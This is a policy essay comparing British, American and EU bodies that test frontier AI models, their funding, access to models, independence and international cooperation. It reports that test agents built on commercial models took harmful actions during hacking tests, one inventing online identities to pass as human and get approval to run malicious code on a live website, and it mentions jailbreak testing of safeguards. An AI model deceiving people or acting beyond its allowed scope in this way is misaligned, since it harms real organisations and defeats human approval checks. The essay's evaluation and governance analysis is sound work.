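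Many of the staff took a pay cut to join. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite this, and cite the Civil Service Commission's support for urgent and specialist recruitment.

Companies share models under voluntary agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Safeguards have also improved. The time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a 40-fold improvement. It is unclear how much of the improvement the institute caused, since companies were working on their safeguards anyway. The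 testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

The institute has also published findings that embarrass the companies. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken harmful actions during its own hacking tests. The Indian Express reported that, in the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pose as a human and get approval to run malicious code on a live website. The disclosure also embarrassed the institute, because its tests had let the agents act against real people and organisations.

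Its influence in government has depended a good deal on a few people. From August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. She divided her time between the two jobs and reported directly to the prime minister, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director.

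Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She stayed at the institute as vice-chair, but the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) did not name a new adviser.

The institute still had the prime minister's attention two months later. On 30 November it published a letter from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated their main warning to a committee of MPs and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

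According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, the Budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of that the institute will get.

The institute's influence over companies is harder to judge because nobody has tested it in a serious dispute. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's representative said the company would treat a warning from the institute or the intelligence services as a top priority, and could stop training or deploying a model that it controlled. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if the evidence of danger was convincing, but the company itself would decide whether it was. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* adds that neither could promise to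 switch off a model running on another firm's computers.

### Seventeen days in autumn

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The British government said publicly only that the institute was still working closely with the US government and the companies.

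Mythos 5.1 is the only model publicly known to have been withheld from the institute. Anthropic released it to a group of American organisations on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of tests before a release. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, so Anthropic was not singling out the institute. He also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

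The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026)). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Consistent with this, Narayan spoke in his speech of having worked to "retain" access.

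Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the two newspaper reports, but it may not be how long the institute went without models. The gap for Mythos 5.1 had already lasted 40 days by 11 October. There may have been no gap for OpenAI's models, because the institute had tested Astra and no later model is known to have been held back.

Diplomacy seems to have ended the restriction. Narayan credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including a gathering for AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Few countries could arrange such a gathering. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

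### The US centre in 2026

The US centre's troubles came from its own government. The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April, and in May it told the centre to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while officials finished an executive order.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It told the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access (Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Some officials complained that this gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect,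 according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. However, a joint test with the UK institute of a Chinese model released in July did become public.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut off the models for all its customers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the dispute was partly about a suspected way to bypass the models' safeguards. The centre, which is part of Lutnick's department, exists to investigate this kind of problem. It seems to have tested one of the models a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes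 that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between the president's advisers. Lutnick lifted the ban after nearly three weeks.

The centre had no larger role in the next decision. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

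In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV observed that the centre was not listed as a participant. Fall resigned the same month, and the administration gave no reason. The secrecy of the new testing framework also worried the industry. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a fear that companies not briefed on the framework would not volunteer for review.

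By November the centre had its new name. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that officials could now alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money (ABC News).

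The American centre has less money than its British counterpart. Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times as much funding, while the Associated Press says it has about eight times as much. The estimates differ mainly because of a loan. Congress gave the centre $10 million for the year, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million to spend over two years. The Associated Press counted only the money from Congress, while Transformer added half of the loan and got $15 million.

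At $1.33 to the pound, the UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million. That is 8.8 times the $10 million Congress provides the centre every year and 5.9 times the $15 million the centre could spend in 2026, so both comparisons are roughly right. The UK institute has more than three times the staff, so on the 2026 figure it has at most about twice as much money per person.

### The EU AI Office

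The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, which it does through the AI Office. It can:

- demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance;
- test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents do not settle the matter or the model may pose a serious risk across the EU;
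- require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. When the Office tests a model, it can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including access to the source code. No British or American tester has these powers.

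The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold already separates models with similar scores. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 50 times that much computing, while Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same, stayed below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but someone must first notice that it is dangerous, so the Office needs good testers.

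The Act lets developers release a model without prior approval, and it largely exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market. The Office would therefore have had trouble using the Act to examine an internal prototype like the one behind most of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

It is too early to say what the powers have achieved, so for now the Office is mainly an example of what a legislature can write into law. The powers were four months old at the start of December 2026, which is hardly enough time for a contested case to end in a fine. Demands for documents can also stay confidential, so outsiders might not hear about the first ones.

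### Four explanations

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Demands for information, tests, restrictions and fines |
| Money for 2026 | About £66 million | $10–15 million | A share of the Commission's budget |
| Closeness to leaders | Directors brief the prime minister | Asked to report informally to the White House | Part of the Commission |
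| Leading developers | Mostly abroad, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London | Mostly at home | Mostly abroad |
| Record so far | Many findings and the prime minister's attention; briefly lost some access | Respected staff; little influence; few publications | Too early to tell |

Legal powers cannot explain why the UK institute has done better than the US centre, because neither has any. Such powers might still have helped the UK institute in September. A House of Commons committee wants a law that guarantees access to models, and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that can pause dangerous training or stop a release. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that under this plan the institute would supply evidence, ministers would decide how much risk to accept, and the regulator would enforce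 their decision. Narayan has said that he would consider compulsory testing if it proved necessary, but at the hearing in October officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

If Britain had passed a law by the summer of 2026 making a test by the institute a condition of selling a model there, it would have worked on a company that did not want to cooperate. But it would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain. And if Washington had issued an order like the one in June instead of a request, Anthropic would have had to break American law to obey the British one. It would almost certainly have stayed out of the British market. The EU's powers have the same limit, since they are strong only once a model is on sale in Europe.

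Money and talent explain more of the difference between the UK and US institutes. The UK institute has several times the money and staff, and companies credit it with finding vulnerabilities, as one would expect if testing depends mainly on skilled people and computing power. However, the US centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Its staff were good enough to assess Anthropic's model, but the officials who made the decision mostly ignored them. A bigger budget would probably have given the centre more findings to report without making anyone more likely to act on them. The centre's work may also be better than it looks, because it cannot publish its findings and depends on companies to mention them.

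Closeness to political leaders has made the UK institute influential but has not so far done the same for the US centre. In Britain, Leung was able to take the institute's evidence to the prime minister, and Burnham asked the institute to publish its warning. The White House stopped the US centre's reports and then moved closer to it. Closeness helps when leaders want to know what the testers have found, but otherwise it makes the testers easier to control. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI safety at the G20 in 2027, so a frightening letter from his own experts was useful to him. The British institute has not yet faced a prime minister who would prefer to keep its findings quiet.

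The location of the companies matters most for access. Because the companies were American, the US government could interrupt the UK institute's work with a request, and the British government could only try to change its mind. Having the companies at home gave power to the US officials who could sign an export order or telephone a chief executive, but it did not make the US centre powerful, as those officials could act without it. Distance may even help a tester in one respect. The columnist in Mint argues that working in London keeps the UK institute away from Silicon Valley's money and groupthink.

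Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four causes, particularly when one is so new. Most plausibly, money and staff largely determine what an institute finds, the companies' home government can decide which foreigners get access, and political leaders decide whether the findings have any influence. A legal power to demand models would make access more secure when companies are reluctant, but not when a foreign government blocks it.

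### Whether a network would have protected the work

If Britain had divided the testing among several bodies, they would probably all have had to wait in September too. The White House was worried about sharing models with foreign partners before it had secured American systems, and that concern would have applied to the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence laboratories as much as to the institute.

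The institute also shares more work than its official status suggests. Since February 2025 it has had a joint team with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Some of its success may therefore come from other bodies' expertise. It still counts as a single agency here because companies deal with one office and the same directors are responsible for the tests and the advice.

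A network could have reduced the effect of the halt in publication in the United States, where one instruction stopped the main public source of American test results from publishing. If a university or non-profit had been testing the same models with a right to publish, the White House could not have stopped its reports so easily. Such outside testing works well for open-weight models and products already on sale, but less well for unreleased models, because a company that wants to please the White House can decline to share them with anyone who might publish.

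At least three US departments and several White House offices had a part in the decisions on frontier models, and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the models. These offices had no settled and public rules about who tested, who advised and who decided, so they did not form a networked design, and their record is not evidence against one. It does show how easily a government with many capable offices can end up without any design, because each new scare gives another office a chance to claim the work.

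A network would also have reduced the effect of losing a director, but the US centre's staff kept testing internally through both changes. The changes mostly damaged its influence and publications, and dividing the testing among more government offices would not have restored either.

### Capture by industry and by government

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, and it can happen without bribery. An institute's staff may come from AI companies and hope to return, its tests may depend on the companies' goodwill, and its minister may want those companies to invest in the country. After a few years of this, the staff can come to share the companies' view of which risks are serious and which demands are reasonable.

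All of these conditions exist in Britain. The institute recruits from the companies it tests, and strict confidentiality agreements prevent its staff from speaking freely. The press release that renamed it in February 2025 also announced a deal with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, so the ministry was courting a company that its institute tested.

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Her complaint concerns ARIA, not the institute, but it shows how few people have influence over British AI policy.

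Conditions that make capture possible do not prove that it has happened. The institute has published an account of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents attacking outsiders, and has told the prime minister that the industry's safety techniques may not be good enough. A captured institute would be unlikely to do either. But these findings did the companies little harm, and the institute deliberately makes no policy recommendations in its main public report. It has not yet had to choose between a company's launch date and acting on a worrying test result, which is the choice that would show its loyalties most clearly. Its good behaviour so far is therefore only weak evidence of how it would use regulatory powers if ministers granted them.

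Companies' support for an institute can also look suspicious. In June OpenAI publicly called for the US centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and it lobbied officials to preserve the centre's power. It may have expected the centre to be lenient, or it may equally have preferred experienced testers to security officials who could delay a launch without explaining why. The second motive would be respectable, but outsiders have no good way to tell the two apart.

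Politicians can capture an institute too. The American case offers stronger evidence of this than of capture by industry, because the White House chose who ran the centre and told it when to stop publishing. Burns's removal after four days, during a dispute with his old employer, looks much more like politics than a safeguard against conflicts of interest. The centre tests that company's work, which could have been used to justify removing him, but a fair rule against moving from a tested company to the centre would cover every company's former staff and apply before the government hired them.

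Britain has had a milder version of this. In 2023 the government asked its new institute to explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Fifteen months later another government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elected ministers are entitled to set priorities, and concentrating on the gravest dangers is sensible, but they changed the institute's scope with a press release. A later minister could remove the study of loss of control in the same way.

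The usual remedies for each kind of capture increase the risk of the other. Public money and public employment make an institute less dependent on companies but more dependent on ministers, and private money does the reverse.

### An endowed body outside government

One idea from 2026 is to set up an endowed body outside government. Donors would provide a large sum once, trustees would invest it, and the returns would fund the body's work. It would then not depend on a budget that a minister could cut or fees that a company could threaten to withdraw.

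It would need a great deal of capital. If the trustees spend 4% of the fund each year, which is roughly what a cautious foundation can afford without running it down, then matching the UK institute's budget takes:

£66 million / 0.04 = £1.65 billion

The £240 million that the institute received in 2025 would produce only £9.6 million a year if the government had put it in an endowment.

The cost of testing may also grow faster than an endowment. Suppose the body's income rises by 3% a year and its costs by 20%, because each generation of models needs longer tests on more computers. After five years it would have about £77 million and need £164 million, so it could pay for less than half of the work. A government can increase a budget after a frightening incident, but an endowed body would have to look for donors, and the most obvious ones would be the AI companies and people who had grown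 rich from them.

Even an institute that lives on investment returns could have a conflict of interest, because many ordinary share funds hold a lot of technology stocks. If its own report caused those stocks to fall, it would lose income. Its trustees could avoid them by accepting somewhat lower returns.

Independence depends on who appoints the trustees as well as on money. Whoever appointed them would have influence over the body for decades. If the trustees appointed their own successors, nobody could easily remove a board that had become lazy or eccentric. With a government institute, Parliament can at least summon the responsible minister and ask why it failed.

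The most serious objection to an endowed body is that it would have no right to classified information and no government to back it when a company refused to cooperate. It would probably be in much the same position as METR or Apollo Research, though with more reliable funding. A foreign government could also shut it out. If the body had been in London in September, the reasons the White House gave for keeping models from the UK institute would have applied to it at least as strongly. Legislators could give it a legal right to examine models and arrange security clearance for some of its staff, but then it would again depend on the government for the access it most needs.

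An endowment makes more sense for a small body that checks the government's testers than for one that replaces them. Such a body could employ one or two dozen people, read the institute's full results under security clearance, repeat some of its tests on open-weight models, and say publicly when ministers withhold findings that would be safe to release. At 4% a year, a £100 million endowment would give it £4 million annually.

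## Whether national institutes can divide the work between them

A Kenyan tester can tell whether a model's answer in Kiswahili is dangerous or merely clumsy, and a British team with its own simulated computer networks can test how well the model hacks. If each country trusted the other's results, neither would need to do both. Since 2024 an international network of AI safety institutes has given governments a chance to try this. Its members cannot give each other orders or budgets, a difficulty that a network inside one country does not have.

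### From Seoul to San Francisco and back

Ten countries and the European Union signed the network's founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the statement set no specific goals. It said only that cooperation "may include" activities such as coordinating research and developing tests together. Germany and Italy signed but did not get seats of their own, and Kenya joined later, which left ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

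The network's members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Shortly beforehand, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network was more a group of separate organisations than a single one. It had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions, and the British and American institutes did the secretarial work.

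In December 2025 the US centre hosted a meeting in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. The network then became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* explains the change of name as a shift towards comparable evaluation methods. That fairly describes what the members were doing, but the new name also suited an American administration that had already removed "safety" from its own centre's name. CAISI (2026) said in February that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

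The network still had all ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then, 20 months after the San Francisco meeting, the members had finished their first piece of shared guidance.

NAAIMES's guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how outside evaluators should run existing tests that a computer can mark. When comparing two models, evaluators should always mark the answers the same way, but they need not always use the same prompts. If they want to know the most each model can do, a prompt that suits only one model will make the other look weaker than it is. They should also check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement.

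A new team could learn a lot from this guide, but it does not cover testing a model's safeguards, testing agents, measuring how much a model helps a person, writing new tests or interpreting the results. Most of the difficult steps in the imagined biological-weapons test fall under one of these topics. The members plan to work on agents next.

### What the joint tests found

| Date | Testers | Models | Subject |
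|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Network members, led by the US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented facts, languages |
| November 2024 | UK and US | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), before release | Biology, hacking, software development, safeguards |
| December 2024 | UK and US | OpenAI's o1, before release | Biology, hacking, software development |
| February 2025 | Network members, led by Singapore | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages |
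| July 2025 | Network members, led by the UK, Singapore and Japan | Open-weight and closed models | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, hacking |
| July 2026 | UK and US | Kimi K3 | Hacking |

The network's first exercise was a pilot for the San Francisco meeting, and its main finding was that small differences in method could change a model's score. Suppose testers in Tokyo and London give the same model the same 200 questions and get scores of 60% and 68%. The gap must come from the prompts, the settings, the marking or chance variation between runs.

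The teams can find the cause by swapping one part of the test at a time. If London marks Tokyo's answers and also gets 68%, the marking explains the gap. If London gets 60%, they can exchange prompts next. Here the disagreement is more useful than either score, because a single institute would have published one of them without knowing how much it depended on its own methods.

The second exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. A language model and human reviewers both assessed the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the language model's assessments also varied with both, so a tester who has checked them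 in English can't assume they are reliable in Telugu.

This exercise came closest to a real division of labour. Fluent speakers have to check the translations and the marks, and an institute in London or Washington cannot easily hire them for every language.

The third exercise dealt with agents, which *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) defines as systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking. The members were mainly trying to learn how to run such tests, so the exercise provides little evidence about which agents are safe. Agents give testers more ways to disagree. UK AISI later reported that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability, so two institutes that set different limits could reach different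 conclusions about the same agent.

In all three exercises, the members mostly did the same work in parallel to compare their methods. This made the exercises closer to rehearsals than to a shared inspection service. None is known to have included a model that was not yet publicly available.

### Britain and the United States

The UK institute and the US centre went further, agreeing in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Late that year they tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Each ran its own tests of Claude in the same four fields, so each had some check on the other's results.

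These seem to be the only joint tests of unreleased American models that the two have published. The UK institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes several later studies of American models, but does not describe any of them as a joint test with the US centre.

The US and UK institutes have both evaluated Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK institute separately estimated a similar lag of four to seven months, which makes both results more believable.

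The two institutes published one set of results together for Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes' assessment came out on 23 July, when a warning could still have had some effect. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's code, but that it never managed to run code of its own choosing. The best models did so on 20 tasks on average.

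Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best two models. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that the model can do this but not how often. The institutes also called the assessment preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run.

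### Did the United States withdraw?

The United States did not withdraw completely from joint testing, though Rost wrote in April 2026 that its withdrawal had frayed the network, whose coordinating role he called "increasingly nominal". His only cited source for the withdrawal is a 2025 statement by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, about the renaming of the UK institute. The US centre had hosted the San Diego meeting and was still a member of the network in July. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on the US government's website three months after Rost's paper.

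But Rost may have noticed something real. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* says that ten countries took part, while the report on the third exercise lists nine participants, every member except the United States. Also, no joint tests of unreleased American models have been published since o1.

The evidence fits the narrower claim that the United States has become more selective about when it cooperates. It tests jointly with Britain when the model is Chinese and no American company's secrets are at stake. The White House's request in September 2026 that American companies withhold new models from the UK institute fits this pattern.

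### Three proposals for organising it

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would be countries with established institutes, which would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares. Associate members, whose work on AI safety was just beginning, would join working groups and see some of the material. Companies, universities and other governments could be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent British and American staff and one to three places rotating among the other core members.

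CSIS, a Washington think tank, was more concerned with what the network would produce. It wanted a published list of goals and deadlines, a meeting about every six months, and a few projects done well. CSIS thought 2024 was too early to give each country a speciality, but suggested that members could later divide the work by expertise, capacity and funding. Members that contributed more would have a greater say. Microsoft, whose models the institutes may test, paid for CSIS's paper. A large company has an interest in countries agreeing on one set of tests, although small countries with few testers would benefit too.

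In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings, 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argued for a "network of networks" rather than consolidation. The safety institutes, the G7, the OECD, standards bodies and others would work in parallel, so that if one forum stalls, another can carry on. Their best example is the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. It began with seven rich countries, gained the support of 49 more governments, and led the OECD to create a system for companies to report how they follow it.

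Kerry and colleagues compare this with the internet, which no central body governs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers can quickly see whether a message has arrived and so tend to notice bad technical rules, whereas a bad test of a dangerous model may look fine for years. Kerry and colleagues call duplicated efforts "natural experiments", but governments learn from an experiment only if somebody compares the results, and their design doesn't assign anyone to do so.

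The network has come closest to CSIS's advice. It has met fairly regularly and has a coordinator and a modest programme on methods. For its latest guidance, Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to prioritise when resources are limited. But these were short papers, and no country has yet had to rely on another's result to make an important decision.

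### Secret findings

Members can easily share their testing software, their definition of an incident or how they set up their institute. Adan and colleagues thought members would be much more reluctant to share details of a model's design, or techniques for drawing out its abilities. A rival country or company could use these to build a more powerful system.

They advised against giving the whole network access to models before release. Members differ in how well they protect information, and companies prefer to choose whom they deal with. The EU AI Office is a member and can fine companies, so a developer that showed a model to the network would also be showing it to a regulator. The network could put little pressure on a company that refused.

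The proposed tiers do not solve this, because they sort countries mainly by how developed their institutes are. Singapore has an established institute and would presumably be a core member with access to all shared resources, but it is not in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that includes Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Adan and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive methods to countries that already share intelligence. That would create a second set of tiers based on trust, which would often place countries differently from the first.

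They also suggest a clearing house for information, modelled on international cooperation against money laundering. In that system, each national financial intelligence unit keeps its own files and answers requests from others. An institute could likewise ask whether anyone had seen a model help with a particular weapon, and receive a yes or no without the details. This would catch some dangers early, but an institute that received only a "yes" would have to trust the sender. Canada's paper for the network similarly argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous data.

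### Unequal capacity

In 2024 the UK institute had about £50 million a year, while most others had budgets of around $10 million, according to CSIS. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up institutes. Australia has since set one up, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says that Australia's institute contributed to the shared guide.

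Unequal ability is a reason for countries to specialise, even when one is better at every kind of test. Suppose that in a month Britain can run ten hacking tests or five Kiswahili tests, and Kenya can run one hacking test or four Kiswahili tests.

| | Hacking tests | Kiswahili tests |
|---|---|---|
| Each country splits its time equally | 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 |
| Kenya does only Kiswahili; Britain spends 90% of its time on hacking | 9 + 0 = 9 | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 |

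The two countries get 3.5 more hacking tests and lose nothing. The numbers are invented, but the gain appears whenever the countries differ in what they are *relatively* good at.

Britain and Kenya get this gain only if each trusts the other's results. Kenya also needs access to the models, and access to unreleased ones depends on companies that have little reason to deal with it. If Kenya's government cut the budget, most of the Kiswahili testing would disappear. Britain would be wise to keep doing its half a test a month, since that gives it people who can spot an odd result.

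CSIS's rule that a country's say should match its contribution fits poorly with this, because it would reward money and staff. A country whose main contribution is knowledge of a language that others lack might never gain much influence, and would then have less reason to keep contributing. The other designs have similar problems. Associate members in the tiered scheme have no vote, and a small institute cannot send people to every forum in a network of networks.

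France's paper on scarce resources is more practical. It recommends that evaluators first identify the decision a test will inform, then run a version that needs few resources to see whether there is anything to find. With open-weight models, a small institute could run this initial test and pass worrying cases to a larger one, as in the influenza network.

### China's absence

China signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 but not the one in Seoul, and it has never belonged to the network. The network therefore includes only one of the two countries that build most leading models.

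Adan and colleagues suggested making China an associate member, or inviting institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory to observe particular projects. Projects end after a fixed time, so members could try working together without a lasting commitment. This still seems the most realistic of the options, but it has become harder. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that China would work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says that observers see the new organization as a rival to American-led efforts. China is offering partnership in regions where the network has few or no members, with one in Africa, one in Southeast Asia and none in Latin America.

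China's absence hampers testing less than it might, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. British and American testers could study GLM-5.2 without Beijing's help. They would need that help if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, or if an incident inside a Chinese company required an investigation.

Kerry and colleagues would probably see a second organisation as useful redundancy. It could be useful if both organisations published their methods and tested some of the same models. If they used different tests and ignored each other's results, a developer could advertise whichever result was more favourable.

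### What countries have actually shared

Institutes have had the most success sharing methods. Several use the UK institute's software, the shared guide builds on an American draft, and Singapore has led work on languages that none of the larger institutes was likely to do alone. Scientific assessment has also become a joint task. The UK institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises the evidence for all governments. Countries give up nothing by taking part in this work, and each gains more than it contributes.

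National institutes share evaluation only in part. They have tested public models together, but unreleased models have been tested only by single countries or by Britain and the United States together. Governments still rely on their own institutes for warnings about a particular model, which is sensible while those warnings depend on secret evidence.

Incident investigation has stayed with national bodies or the companies. When the UK institute's own test agents acted against real people and organisations, the institute investigated itself. But an agent can attack a computer in another country within seconds, and investigators there may need records that only the country where the attack began can demand. Adan and colleagues listed incident definitions among the easiest things for members to share, and agreeing on a common definition would be an easy first step.

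The EU's 27 members have given the European Commission the power to fine AI developers on their behalf, even though enforcement seems to be the function countries would be least willing to share. They did it through a binding law, and they had a common court to settle disputes and decades of practice with such arrangements. The international network has none of these, and its members have not asked for them.
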